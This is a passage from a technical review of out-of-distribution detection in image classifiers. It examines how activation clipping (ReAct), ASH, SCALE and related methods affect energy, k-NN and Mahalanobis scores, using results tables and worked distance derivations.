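The *GEODE* paper also reports a much larger failure of k-NN, under a training method that controls direction instead of length. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tune a classifier with a collection of auxiliary OOD images. For each of these, they add to the loss the average size of the cosine between its feature vector and the weights of each class:

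(1/C) Σ_c |cos(h, w_c)|

Here C is the number of classes. The loss is zero when h is at a right angle to every weight vector, which means h lies in the classifier's null space. With 10 classes and 512 units, this space has at least 502 dimensions. When h lies in it, the logits equal the constants b_c, so the classifier's output is nearly flat and output-based scores flag the image.

When Abrahao reimplemented this method on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 93.75, but k-NN fell to 14.38. The OOD image was therefore closer to its neighbors than the ID image was in about 86% of ID-OOD pairs. On CIFAR-100, k-NN's AUROC was 19.84.

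Abrahao's explanation is that if ID vectors lie in the space spanned by the weights and OOD vectors in the null space, they always meet at a right angle. The distance between them is then

√(‖h_ID‖² + ‖h_OOD‖²)

whichever class the ID image belongs to. This removes differences between classes, but it does not explain the failure. After normalization, every such distance would be √2, or 1.41, far more than the 0.45 between two ID vectors at a cosine of 0.9. Detection should be nearly perfect.

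The geometry of Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned WideResNet also looks favorable to k-NN. After fine-tuning, the average distance to the class mean was 1.47 for ID images and 6.18 for OOD images, compared with 2.31 and 3.08 before. The average cosines were 0.98 for ID images and 0.31 for OOD images. Wu and colleagues did not run k-NN on this network, and their auxiliary and test images differed from Abrahao's.

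The separation was incomplete in Abrahao's network. ID vectors had 61% of their squared length in the space spanned by the weights and OOD vectors had 7%, so both groups had sizeable components in the null space. Even if those components pointed the same way, the cosine between a typical ID vector and a typical OOD vector would be at most about 0.81, which is probably still lower than the cosine between most ID images and their neighbors.

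However, the k-th neighbor is not necessarily typical. If fine-tuning gathered the OOD vectors into a tight cluster and also moved a few dozen unusual training images into it, every OOD image would have close neighbors. Removing those training images from the bank would test this explanation.

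## Clipping high activations: the ReAct method and its limits

Unlike L2 normalization, clipping acts on each unit separately and usually changes both the length and the direction of a feature vector. *ReAct* (short for "rectified activations"; Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) introduced clipping to improve scores computed from the classifier's outputs, such as the energy score. Researchers later used it before a nearest-neighbor search.

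### Spikes in a few units

Sun, Guo and Li averaged the activation of each of the 2,048 units in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 over many images. The averages were similar across units for ImageNet photographs but varied widely for iNaturalist's plant images, with some units averaging much higher than the rest. The pattern was the same for SUN, Places and Textures as for iNaturalist.

A few very active units can produce a large logit. Suppose an ID image activates 200 units at 1. Twenty of them have a weight of 0.5 for the predicted class and the rest have a weight of zero, so the logit is 10. An OOD image activates only four units, but each at 5 and with a weight of 0.5, so its logit is also 10. Capping activations at 1 leaves the ID logit at 10 and lowers the OOD logit to 2. Before capping, the OOD vector has a length of 10 and the ID vector 14.1, so an OOD vector can contain a few very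 high activations and still be shorter than an ID vector.

ReAct replaces the feature vector h by

min(h, c)

unit by unit, and then computes the logits as usual. The cap c is the same for every unit. Users set it at a percentile of the activations that ID images produce, so with the 90th percentile, 90% of ID activations lie below c. The network needs no retraining. On iNaturalist, clipping lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 55.72 to 20.38.

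Like Yu and colleagues, Sun, Guo and Li suspect that batch normalization causes the spikes on unfamiliar images. When they replaced its training statistics with ones from a batch of iNaturalist images, the spikes disappeared and the AUROC rose from 89.95 to 99.59, compared with 96.22 for clipping. A working detector can't do this, because it would need a batch of images already known to be OOD. Batch normalization can't be the only cause, because networks with two other kinds of normalization had similar spikes. Clipping lowered the FPR95 from 66.28 to 51.58 with one kind and from 50.34 to 26.80 with the other.

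### Where to put the cap

Sun, Guo and Li tried seven percentiles on the ResNet-50. The table gives their results with the energy score, averaged over the four usual ImageNet test sets.

| Percentile | Cap c | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
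| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

A cap that affects only the top 1% of ID activations gives about half of the largest improvement without reducing accuracy. So a small number of extreme values causes much of the energy score's detection error on this network.

Halving the cap from its best setting of 1.00 to 0.50 makes the detector worse than it is without clipping, because a low cap also removes ordinary differences between active units. With the cap at the 10th percentile of activations, most units are clipped to the same value, and the classifier is almost always wrong.

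Clipping at the 90th percentile lowers accuracy by 1.3 points. A system can avoid this loss by using the clipped vector only for the outlier score and classifying from the original vector.

Clipping helped the energy score much more than it helped the maximum softmax probability, whose FPR95 on ImageNet fell only from 66.95 to 58.28. On CIFAR-10, both improved by less than 3 points.

### The rectified-Gaussian argument

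Sun, Guo and Li also give a theoretical reason why clipping should lower OOD activations more than ID ones. They model an ID activation as a Gaussian variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and replace its negative values with zero, as a ReLU does. Clipping then lowers the average activation by

σ φ(u) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(u)), where u = (c − μ)/σ

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density, and Φ(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below u. The formula gives the average amount by which activations exceed the cap, with the excess counted as zero for activations below it.

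For OOD activations, the model stretches the part of the curve above μ by a factor of 1 − ε, with ε negative, which gives it a longer upper tail. The reduction becomes

(1 − ε)² σ φ(v) − (1 − ε)(c − μ)(1 − Φ(v)), where v = (c − μ)/((1 − ε)σ)

With μ = 0.5, c = 1, σ = 0.5 and no skew, clipping lowers the average activation by 0.04. Doubling σ raises this reduction to 0.20, while changing only the skew, to ε = −0.4, raises it to 0.14. Both changes together raise it to 0.48, more than eleven times the original.

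The step from activations to logits is weaker, because lower activations lower every logit only if the weights of each class have a positive sum. Sun, Guo and Li say that one can assume this, because adding the same constant to all the weights leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But adding the constant changes the energy score by the constant times the sum of the activations. They note that their experiments didn't need the condition.

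If clipping lowers all the logits by similar amounts, the energy score falls but the softmax probabilities stay about the same. This fits the finding that clipping improves detection more with the energy score than with softmax confidence. The argument also implies that clipping should help little, or do harm, in networks where ID activations are as variable and skewed as OOD ones.

### Methods that keep the large activations

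Two later methods, ASH and SCALE, leave the highest activations in place or even increase them. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set out how they work. ASH deletes the activations below a chosen percentile of the image's own feature vector and has three versions. ASH-P leaves the survivors unchanged, ASH-B gives them all one common value, and ASH-S multiplies them by e^r, where

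r = Q / Q_p

Q is the sum of all activations, and Q_p is the sum of those above the percentile. SCALE multiplies the whole vector by e^r without removing any activations.

Fang and colleagues list results for these methods on the ResNet-50 of the threshold table. The values are FPR95.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 |
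| Energy with ReAct | 20.38 | 24.20 | 33.85 | 47.30 | 31.43 |
| ASH-B | 14.21 | 22.08 | 33.45 | 21.17 | 22.73 |
| ASH-S | 11.49 | 27.98 | 39.78 | 11.93 | 22.80 |
| SCALE | 9.50 | 23.27 | 34.51 | 12.93 | 20.05 |

About three quarters of SCALE's lead over ReAct comes from Textures. SCALE and ReAct are nearly equal on SUN and Places, where ReAct does better than ASH-S.

The benefit of SCALE is hard to reconcile with the claim that high activations are harmful in themselves. SCALE multiplies every unit by the same factor, e^r, so the spikes stay just as large relative to the other units. Its whole benefit comes from the size of that factor. Because L2 normalization removes the factor, SCALE can't affect a k-NN score computed on L2-normalized features.

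That factor depends on how evenly the activations are spread. Suppose one image has activations 3, 3, 2 and 2, and another has 7, 2, 1 and 0. Both sum to 10. If Q_p is the sum of the top two activations, r is 10/6 for the first image and 10/9 for the second, so SCALE multiplies the first vector by 5.3 and the second by 3.0. A cap of 3 would leave the first sum at 10 and cut the second to 6. Both operations therefore give the evenly spread image a larger sum than the other image, by a similar ratio.

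The harm therefore seems to come from activation being concentrated in a few units rather than from high values as such. Clipping reduces the effect of this concentration by removing the excess, and SCALE reduces it by scaling up concentrated vectors less. ASH-B is also consistent with this explanation, since it gives all surviving units the same value.

Concentrated activations do not always indicate unfamiliar images, though. The theory behind SCALE requires ID activations to have a higher mean, relative to their standard deviation, than OOD activations. Guglielmo and Masana checked this condition in four standard set-ups from the OpenOOD benchmark and found it false in three. Where it is false, the theory implies that deleting small activations should work better than scaling at most percentiles. Yet in their results SCALE had a lower FPR95 than ASH-P in three of the four set-ups. The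 exception was CIFAR-10, where SCALE had 71.77 and ASH-P had 52.55. The condition is thus a poor guide to which method will work, perhaps because the result also depends on the percentile.

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, RAS, replaces every activation instead of clipping only the high ones. It sorts the activations of each training image and averages the sorted lists to get a list of reference values. In a test image, the most active unit receives the highest reference value, the second most active unit receives the second highest, and so on. Every image then has the same set of activations, and therefore the same norm, so images differ only in the order of their units. The replacement lowers some activations and raises others. Guglielmo and Masana found that both changes improve detection, so an explanation based only on excessive activations is incomplete.

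### The record on other networks

Guglielmo and Masana compared these methods, with tuned settings where needed, on several networks. The table shows FPR95 with the energy score.

| Network | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.24 | 51.12 | 77.47 | 71.77 | 40.16 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.26 | 54.93 | 54.29 | 54.60 | 52.31 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50.46 | 42.46 | 35.05 | 34.02 | 40.92 |
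| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 72.29 | 49.01 | 81.21 | 79.70 | 46.87 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 93.29 | 64.06 | 99.67 | 76.53 | 45.29 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 88.48 | 66.15 | 98.71 | 89.52 | 55.19 |

ASH-S and SCALE clearly outperform ReAct on the ResNet-50 but do worse than ReAct on the three newer architectures. ReAct lowers the error on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where it raises the error slightly.

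Clipping helped less on the 44 ImageNet classifiers on which Müller and Hein tested Mahalanobis++. It improved the energy score on 32 of them, but the average FPR95 fell only from 53.0 to 51.0. EfficientNetV2-L improved the most, from 74.2 to 57.4. Three ResNets got worse, with the largest losses on ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, where FPR95 rose from about 82 to more than 99, and a smaller one on a ResNet-50, from 95.9 to 99.4. Without these three, the average gain would be 3.0 points.

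This ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the one in the ReAct paper but classifies ImageNet more accurately (80.9% against 75.1%). Its energy score was no better than guessing before clipping, and clipping did not make it useful. On the SupCon ResNet-50, clipping lowered the error from 47.3 to 42.1. How a network was trained can therefore matter more than its architecture.

ASH-S had an average error of 90.7 over the 44 networks, far worse than the plain energy score. On the SupCon ResNet-50, however, its error of 40.6 was the lowest among the sixteen scores that Müller and Hein compared.

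Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier added ReAct to nine output-based detection scores on VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks. On average, it made all nine worse as measured by AUGRC, which reflects how many errors go undetected across all thresholds. Versions with clipping still reached the leading group in eight settings. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier clipped before the last max-pooling layer, an important difference from the original test, in which Sun, Guo and Li clipped the final feature vector and found that clipping earlier layers gave weaker results.

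Clipping has also done poorly outside image recognition. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognize real or imagined movements from electrical brain signals. Each time, they left one movement out of training and tested whether seven detectors could flag it. Across three datasets, they report only one significant gain from clipping at the 90th percentile, for a Gaussian density model, although their results table also shows a significant p-value for k-NN on another dataset. On the largest dataset, five methods had a p-value of 1.000. If the test looked only for improvement, clipping usually made those five methods worse.

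Mulder and colleagues noticed that ID signals often produced higher activations than OOD signals. When this happens, clipping reduces ID activations more than OOD activations, the opposite of what ReAct assumes. Most of their detectors also did little better than guessing before clipping, so the experiment is better evidence about ReAct's assumption than about how well clipping works on a good detector.

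### Features that can be negative

ReAct, ASH and SCALE all come from work on networks whose final activations pass through a ReLU and so can't be negative. Many newer networks don't have this ReLU. Of ten highly accurate ImageNet classifiers that Guglielmo and Masana list, only two have no negative features.

The cap in ReAct has no effect on large negative activations, but these can raise a logit just as much as positive ones when their weights are negative. An activation of −5 with a weight of −0.5 adds 2.5 to the logit, the same as an activation of 5 with a weight of 0.5. A cap of 1 reduces the positive activation's contribution to 0.5 but leaves the negative activation's at 2.5. Clipping only high activations can still help, as the results for ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 show.

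Negative values cause more problems for ASH and SCALE. With non-negative activations, Q is at least as large as Q_p, so r is never below 1. But with activations 4, 1, −2 and −4, Q is −1 and Q_p, the sum of the top two, is 5. The ratio r is then −0.2, so SCALE shrinks the vector by 18% instead of enlarging it, and the scaling factor no longer measures how evenly the activations are spread.

ASH-P doesn't use this ratio, yet its FPR95 was 98.74 on ViT-B/16 and 99.80 on ConvNeXt-B, so the ratio isn't the only problem. When most units fall below the chosen percentile, ASH deletes large negative activations along with the small ones, although they may carry as much information as the positive activations it keeps. Most of Müller and Hein's 44 networks are transformers or modern convolutional networks, which probably explains much of ASH-S's poor average.

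### Separate limits for each unit

A single cap treats all units alike, even if one unit is normally five times as active as another. Three refinements, which Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *TSRE*, describe and compare, give each unit its own upper and lower limit. The simplest, BATS, uses

μ_i − λσ_i and μ_i + λσ_i

where μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of unit i on the training data and λ sets the width. The lower limit makes the method suitable for negative features. It can also matter after a ReLU. With μ_i = 0.4, σ_i = 0.3 and λ = 1, the limits are 0.1 and 0.7, so an inactive unit rises from 0 to 0.1.

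LAPS also varies the width from unit to unit. For the upper limit it replaces λ by

λ + m(μ̄ − μ_i) + n(σ̄ − σ_i)

where μ̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation over all units, and m and n are constants. The lower limit uses the same expression with the sign of m reversed. If m is positive, units with a low mean get a range that extends further upwards and less far downwards.

TSRE, Gao and colleagues' method, adjusts the width according to how active a unit is and how well it separates the classes. It then shifts both limits to allow for skew, since real activations are far from Gaussian. The measure of class separation combines the variance of a unit's class averages with their cosine similarity. But each class average is a single number here, and the cosine similarity of two positive numbers is always 1, so in a network with positive activations only the variance can distinguish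 one unit from another.

The table gives average FPR95 with the energy score.

| Network | Energy | ReAct | BATS | LAPS | TSRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 58.41 | 32.68 | 30.16 | 23.68 | 20.85 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 58.59 | 41.18 | 41.90 | 29.05 | 26.29 |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 62.39 | 50.18 | 53.11 | 34.99 | 27.60 |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 60.74 | 59.93 | 57.48 | 56.17 | 52.05 |

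BATS beats ReAct on two networks and loses to it on two, so separate limits alone do not consistently improve on ReAct. LAPS, which adapts the width of the limits, brings a larger improvement. On MobileNet-V2, removing the class-separation term from TSRE raised the error from 27.60 to 33.76, close to the level of LAPS. Removing the skew correction raised it to 32.35, and removing the activity term raised it to 29.01.

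On the ResNet-50, TSRE comes within a point of SCALE's 20.05, so careful clipping can perform about as well as a method that leaves the spikes in place. But the table covers only older convolutional networks, so it doesn't show whether two-sided limits solve the problem of negative features in transformers.

Results for the same method also vary between papers. Fang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 44.01 for BATS on the ResNet-50, almost 14 points worse than Gao and colleagues' figure, although both papers report 58.41 for plain energy. The most likely reason is that the papers used different limits.

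### Tuning without knowing the outliers

Choosing the cap requires some idea of what OOD inputs look like. Sun, Guo and Li chose the 90th percentile using images of random Gaussian noise, and it also performed best of the seven percentiles on the real test sets. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether noise works as well on other networks.

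They compared it with two alternatives. One uses adversarial images, which are ID images with pixels changed slightly to increase the classifier's loss. For the other, the researchers train several copies of the network, each with some classes held out, and choose the setting that best separates the held-out classes from the rest. The table shows their AUROC results for each network, averaged over the test sets.

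| Network | Method | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ReAct | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ASH | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ReAct | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ASH | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | ReAct | 79.8 | 81.8 | 81.5 |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | ASH | 83.0 | 82.4 | 82.7 |

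Tuning ReAct on noise gave the best results on the ResNet-50, the architecture for which Sun, Guo and Li had used noise, and the worst on the other two networks. On CIFAR-100, the tuning data also changed which method did best, with ASH ahead after tuning on noise and ReAct ahead after tuning on held-out classes. With images of handwritten digits as the OOD set, ReAct's AUROC on CIFAR-100 ranged from 66.3 with noise to 77.3 with held-out classes.

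Tuning may also explain why two tests of ReAct on ConvNeXt-B disagree. Without clipping, the energy score had a similar FPR95 in both, 93.3 for Guglielmo and Masana and 90.9 for Müller and Hein. Clipping lowered it to 64.1 in the first test, which used a tuned cap, but only to 86.9 in the second.

Tuning the cap on held-out classes gave ReAct the best or second-best average on all three networks in the table, without using any OOD images. But Mondal and colleagues trained ten reduced networks for each number of missing classes on CIFAR-100, and five on ImageNet. This extra training removes one of ReAct's main advantages, which is that it works on a finished network without further training.

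## What clipping does to nearest-neighbor distances

ReAct caps high activations because a few of them can produce a large logit. A k-NN score does not use logits, so this reason does not apply to it. In the example from the previous section, an OOD image had four units at 5 and an ID image had 200 units at 1. A cap of 1 sharply lowers the OOD logit. It also turns the OOD vector's four 5s into four 1s, but this does not change the vector's direction, and the ID vector stays the same. The distance between the two normalized vectors is therefore the same with or without clipping.

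Without normalization, the cap would make this OOD image harder to detect. If its four active units are among the 200 that the ID image activates, the cap reduces the raw distance between the two vectors from 16.1 to 14.0.

A spike on a unit with a positive weight always raises the logit. Its effect on a normalized distance also depends on the neighbor's feature vector. The spike brings the vector closer to a neighbor that shares it and usually moves it away from a neighbor that doesn't.

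### Shared and unshared spikes

The table shows both cases for vectors with four units and a cap of c = 1. The values are calculated from the distance formula, not measured.

| Pair of vectors | Normalized distance | Normalized distance after clipping | Raw distance | Raw distance after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0, 1) | 0.277 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (5, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.70 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |

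The vectors (5, 1, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0, 1) share one large activation, but their smaller activations are in different positions. The large activation accounts for 25/26 of each vector's squared length, so the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Clipping activations at 1 turns them into (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), which lowers their cosine similarity from about 0.96 to 0.5.

The vectors (5, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same active units and differ only in how strongly the first is active. Clipping at 1 makes them identical.

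The effect of a shared spike follows a simple formula. Suppose two vectors have the same activation s on one unit, and their remaining parts both have length r, with a cosine of ρ between them. The squared distance after normalization is

2r²(1 − ρ) / (s² + r²)

Increasing s reduces the distance, however different the remaining parts are. With r = 1 and ρ = 0, lowering s from 5 to 1 raises the squared distance from 2/26 to 1.

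Raw distances can't rise in this way. For any two activations a and b,

|min(a, c) − min(b, c)| ≤ |a − b|

so clipping leaves every raw distance the same or makes it smaller. It can expose a hidden difference only if the detector also normalizes.

Whether clipping improves detection depends on which images share spikes. It helps if OOD images share spikes with their training neighbors, because clipping then moves them apart. It also helps if ID images differ from their neighbors mainly in the height of a few spikes, because clipping brings them together and lowers the threshold. Clipping does harm if it moves ID images away from their neighbors or brings OOD images closer to theirs. For example, an OOD image with a spike that no training image has is easy to detect, and clipping the spike makes it harder to detect.

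### How much weight the highest activations carry

One spike matters far less in a vector with thousands of units than in one with few units. An activation of 5 contributes about 3% of the squared length of a vector of length 28 and 25% for a vector of length 10, so it has more influence on the direction of the shorter vector.

Even after clipping, the highest activations together can account for much of a feature vector's squared length. The caps that Sun, Guo and Li list for the 65th to 99th percentiles on the cross-entropy ResNet-50 are within 15% of the same percentiles of an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.43. If a typical image's activations follow that distribution, the most active tenth of the units accounts for 60% of the squared length. Capping at the 90th percentile would lower that share to 40% and reduce the vector's length from about 28 to 23.

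A cosine is a sum of products, so it gives large activations extra weight. Clipping them makes the comparison depend less on the few hundred most active units and more on the others. This should help when the moderately active units separate ID from OOD images better than the most active ones, but we can't tell from the calculation whether they do.

### Clipping before or after scaling

The result of clipping and scaling to unit length depends on their order. Take the direction (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), which has length 1. A cap of 1 doesn't affect it. At length 4, the same direction gives the vector (3.6, 1.2, 1.2, 0.4), which clipping turns into (1, 1, 1, 0.4). After normalization, the clipped vector is 0.517 away from the original direction.

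The next table, also a derivation, gives the result for several lengths.

| Length before clipping | Vector after clipping | Distance from the original direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.265 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1, 0.4) | 0.517 |
| 10 or more | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.632 |

L2 normalization alone maps vectors that differ only in length to the same point. Clipping the activations first leaves a short vector's direction unchanged but turns a long vector towards the direction in which all its active units are equal. The distance between normalized vectors therefore depends on their original lengths, even though normalization gives them all the same length.

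Clipping could help detect OOD images that normalization alone misses because their vectors are short but point the same way as a long training vector. It would also separate ID images whose vectors differ only in length, so it could make detection worse in a network where ID norms vary widely.

After clipping, the cosine between very long vectors depends only on which units are active. If two such vectors have 100 active units each and share 80 of them, their cosine approaches 0.8, whatever the original activations were. A very low cap has the same effect on vectors of ordinary length.

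Scaling first gives a different operation. Clipping a normalized vector at a cap t gives

min(h/‖h‖, t) = min(h, t‖h‖) / ‖h‖

Clipping a normalized vector at t is the same as clipping the original vector h at t times its length, then dividing by that length. The length of h has no influence on the result, because doubling h also doubles the cap. No coordinate of a unit vector can exceed 1, so t = 1 would change nothing, and t must be much smaller than an ordinary ReAct cap. For a vector of length 28, a ReAct cap of c = 1 corresponds to t = 0.036.

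Whether the detector clips before or after normalizing, it has to process the feature bank and the test images the same way. If the bank holds the unclipped vector (5, 1, 1, 1) and the detector clips the same image's features at test time, the image ends up 0.70 away from its own stored copy.

### A bound on the norm

Clipping also limits how long a vector can be. If no activation is negative, every unit of the clipped vector lies between 0 and c, so its norm is at most

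c√m

where m is the number of units. The raw distance between two clipped vectors has the same upper limit. With 2,048 units and c = 1, the limit is 45.3. A vector with only a active units can't be longer than c√a, so an image with four active units has a norm of at most 2 after clipping.

Norms still vary below this bound. With the exponential distribution above, a typical ID vector has a length of 23 after clipping, about half the maximum. Clipping does not change a vector whose activations all lie below the cap. Short OOD vectors can therefore still lie close to short training vectors, and a detector that uses raw distances can misclassify them as ID.

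If features can be negative, capping high activations does not bound the norm, and it leaves shared negative spikes in place. For example, the vectors (−5, 1, 0, 0) and (−5, 0, 0, 1) are 0.277 apart after normalization, with or without an upper cap of 1.

### The measured gain on the SupCon network

Sun and colleagues added ReAct to normalized k-NN on their SupCon ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The average FPR95 over the usual four test sets fell from 38.47 to 26.45, and the average AUROC rose from 90.91 to 93.76. This is the cleanest measurement of clipping's effect on k-NN, because both results use the same network and test sets.

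Clipping removed 31% of the false positives and closed 31% of the gap to a perfect AUROC, so it improved the overall ranking of images, not just the distances of the few ID images that set the threshold.

Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to the suppression of overly high activations on OOD images. The calculations above show that suppressing these activations does not by itself move an OOD image farther from the training data. A better explanation would need to show whether OOD images have the same high activations as their nearest training images, or whether clipping made ID images more alike. The paper reports only the two averages, not results for each test set or distances before and after clipping.

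The paper also gives neither the cap nor the order of clipping and scaling, and Sun's dissertation repeats the result without a new test. A cap of 1 applied after scaling would have had no effect, so the researchers must have clipped first or used a much smaller cap. In the published pseudocode for NNGuide, Park, Jung and Teoh scale the vectors inside the scoring function. If ReAct modifies the features before they enter this function, as it normally does, clipping comes before scaling in NNGuide.

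### Finding the right baseline for a second result

Park, Jung and Teoh also report an average FPR95 of 42.42 for k-NN with ReAct on a ResNet-50, over the same four test sets. How much clipping helped depends on which trained ResNet-50 they used. Their supplement gives 43.22 for k-NN without clipping, which would make the gain less than one point. But Sun and colleagues report 54.32 for the standard cross-entropy ResNet-50, with the same bank size and k, which would make the gain about 12 points.

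The unclipped figure of 43.22 almost certainly comes from the SupCon network. Park, Jung and Teoh downloaded the model from Sun and colleagues' code repository, and its classification accuracy (78.73%) is much closer to the SupCon network's (79.10%) than to the cross-entropy network's (75.08%). Park and colleagues do not say in the supplement whether they used the same model for the tests with clipping.

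The table shows the clipped results alongside both possible baselines. The SupCon column comes from Park, Jung and Teoh. In the cross-entropy column, the NNGuide value comes from Fang and colleagues, and the other values come from Sun and colleagues.

| Score | SupCon, no clipping | Cross-entropy, no clipping | With ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 50.06 | 66.95 | 55.72 |
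| Energy | 39.62 | 58.41 | 32.69 |
| k-NN | 43.22 | 54.32 | 42.42 |
| Mahalanobis | 46.34 | 87.43 | 47.90 |
| NNGuide | 26.86 | 34.39 | 19.72 |

The clipped results probably come from the cross-entropy network. On that network, Sun, Guo and Li measured an FPR95 of 58.28 for the clipped softmax score and 31.43 for the clipped energy score, both close to the values in the last column. If the results came from the SupCon network, clipping would have raised the softmax error on iNaturalist from 29.74 to 44.36. The clipped k-NN result of 42.42 would also be 16 points above the 26.45 that Sun and colleagues report for that network, although the two papers' unclipped results on it differ by only about 4 points.

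On this reading, clipping lowered k-NN's error by 11.9 points on the cross-entropy network, almost exactly as much as on the SupCon network. The close match is partly luck, because the 11.9-point gain compares errors reported by different research groups. On the SupCon network, Park, Jung and Teoh's k-NN error was 4 points higher than Sun and colleagues' with the same settings. A similar difference on the cross-entropy network would put the true gain closer to 16 points.

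The gain varied a lot between test sets:

| Test set | k-NN, no clipping | k-NN with ReAct | Energy with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 59.08 | 37.05 | 19.99 |
| SUN | 69.53 | 55.73 | 29.67 |
| Places | 77.09 | 67.99 | 39.70 |
| Textures | 11.56 | 8.92 | 41.42 |

Clipping helped k-NN most on iNaturalist and least on Textures, where its error was already low. It helped the energy score more than it helped k-NN. Before clipping, k-NN had a slightly lower average error than energy on this network, but afterwards its average error was almost 10 points higher. Clipped k-NN beat clipped energy only on Textures, by more than 30 points.

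### Mahalanobis distance with ReAct

The Mahalanobis result is harder to interpret because implementations of this score differ so much. In the cross-entropy column, the error is 87.43 without clipping and 47.90 with it, but the difference of about 40 points can't safely be attributed to clipping. On the SupCon network without clipping, Sun and colleagues report 63.24 for a Mahalanobis score, while Park, Jung and Teoh report 46.34. Müller and Hein found an average error of 49.5 on another cross-entropy ResNet-50, with different test sets and no clipping.

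Clipping did almost nothing if Park, Jung and Teoh's own Mahalanobis detector would have scored about 50 on the unclipped cross-entropy network, but it greatly improved a detector that barely worked if the score would have been 87. Finding out requires running the same code on the same network without the cap.

There is some reason to expect a benefit, because clipping removes high values that can distort the covariance matrix.

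### Combining clipped outputs with neighbors

NNGuide with ReAct performed best among the clipped scores that Park, Jung and Teoh tested, with an average FPR95 of 19.72 and an AUROC of 95.45. Clipping improved NNGuide with every network they used. The gain was 14.7 points over the cross-entropy baseline and 7.1 points over the SupCon baseline.

Clipping changes both the cosines and the energies that NNGuide uses, and the energy score used alone benefits greatly from clipping, so this gain can't be attributed to the change in distances alone.

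Nearest neighbors still greatly improve detection after clipping. The error is 32.69 for clipped energy and 19.72 for clipped NNGuide, which also uses the neighbors. Almost half of this improvement came from Textures, where the error fell from 41.42 to 17.27. Textures is also the test set on which clipped k-NN is far better than clipped energy. The k-NN and energy scores therefore complement each other, as they did without clipping.

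Fang and colleagues ran matched comparisons of their PCA detectors by multiplying the energy score, with and without ReAct, by a term that falls as the reconstruction error rises. The values below are average FPR95 on the cross-entropy ResNet-50.

| Reconstruction error | With energy | With clipped energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.41 | 31.43 |
| PCA, divided by the feature norm | 49.50 | 18.66 |
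| CoP (PCA on normalized features) | 47.02 | 19.73 |
| CoRP (Gaussian kernel on normalized features) | 32.65 | 17.68 |

Clipping lowered the error by 27 to 31 points in the first three rows and by 15 points with CoRP, whose error was already lower. On Textures, CoRP did slightly worse with clipped energy (12.57) than with ordinary energy (12.11). As with NNGuide, much of the overall gain must come from the better energy score.

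The choice of reconstruction error mattered much less after clipping. The gap between the best and worst choices shrank from 17 points with ordinary energy to 2 points with clipped energy. CoP also lost its small lead over norm-corrected PCA. A better detector for directions therefore helps less once the score it supplements has improved.

### Changing the low activations instead

Another way to change activations before a neighbor search, besides capping them, is to delete the low ones. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports adding such a method, ASH, to k-NN on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The k-NN baseline had an average FPR95 of 28.49 and an AUROC of 94.73. The baseline's results are identical to those of Sun and colleagues on four of the five test sets, so the comparison uses a familiar detector.

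k-NN searches with the last feature vector, so the researchers applied ASH one step earlier, after the network's fourth block. ASH-S, which enlarges the remaining activations, improved on the baseline whenever it deleted between 65% and 90% of the activations. ASH-B, which sets all remaining activations to one value, helped greatly when it deleted 40% but not when it deleted more.

Scaling features to unit length removes the enlargement in ASH-S, as it does with SCALE. So if the detector normalizes its features, as in the set-up that the paper follows, the improvement must come from deleting the low activations.

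The results for ASH-B also make sense in terms of distances. ASH-B gives all surviving activations the same value, so the only information left is their positions. With 40% deleted, most activations still remain. Heavier deletion leaves fewer positions to compare, and ASH-B, unlike ASH-S, has no differences in activation strength to compensate.

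## How much of the gain belongs to each operation

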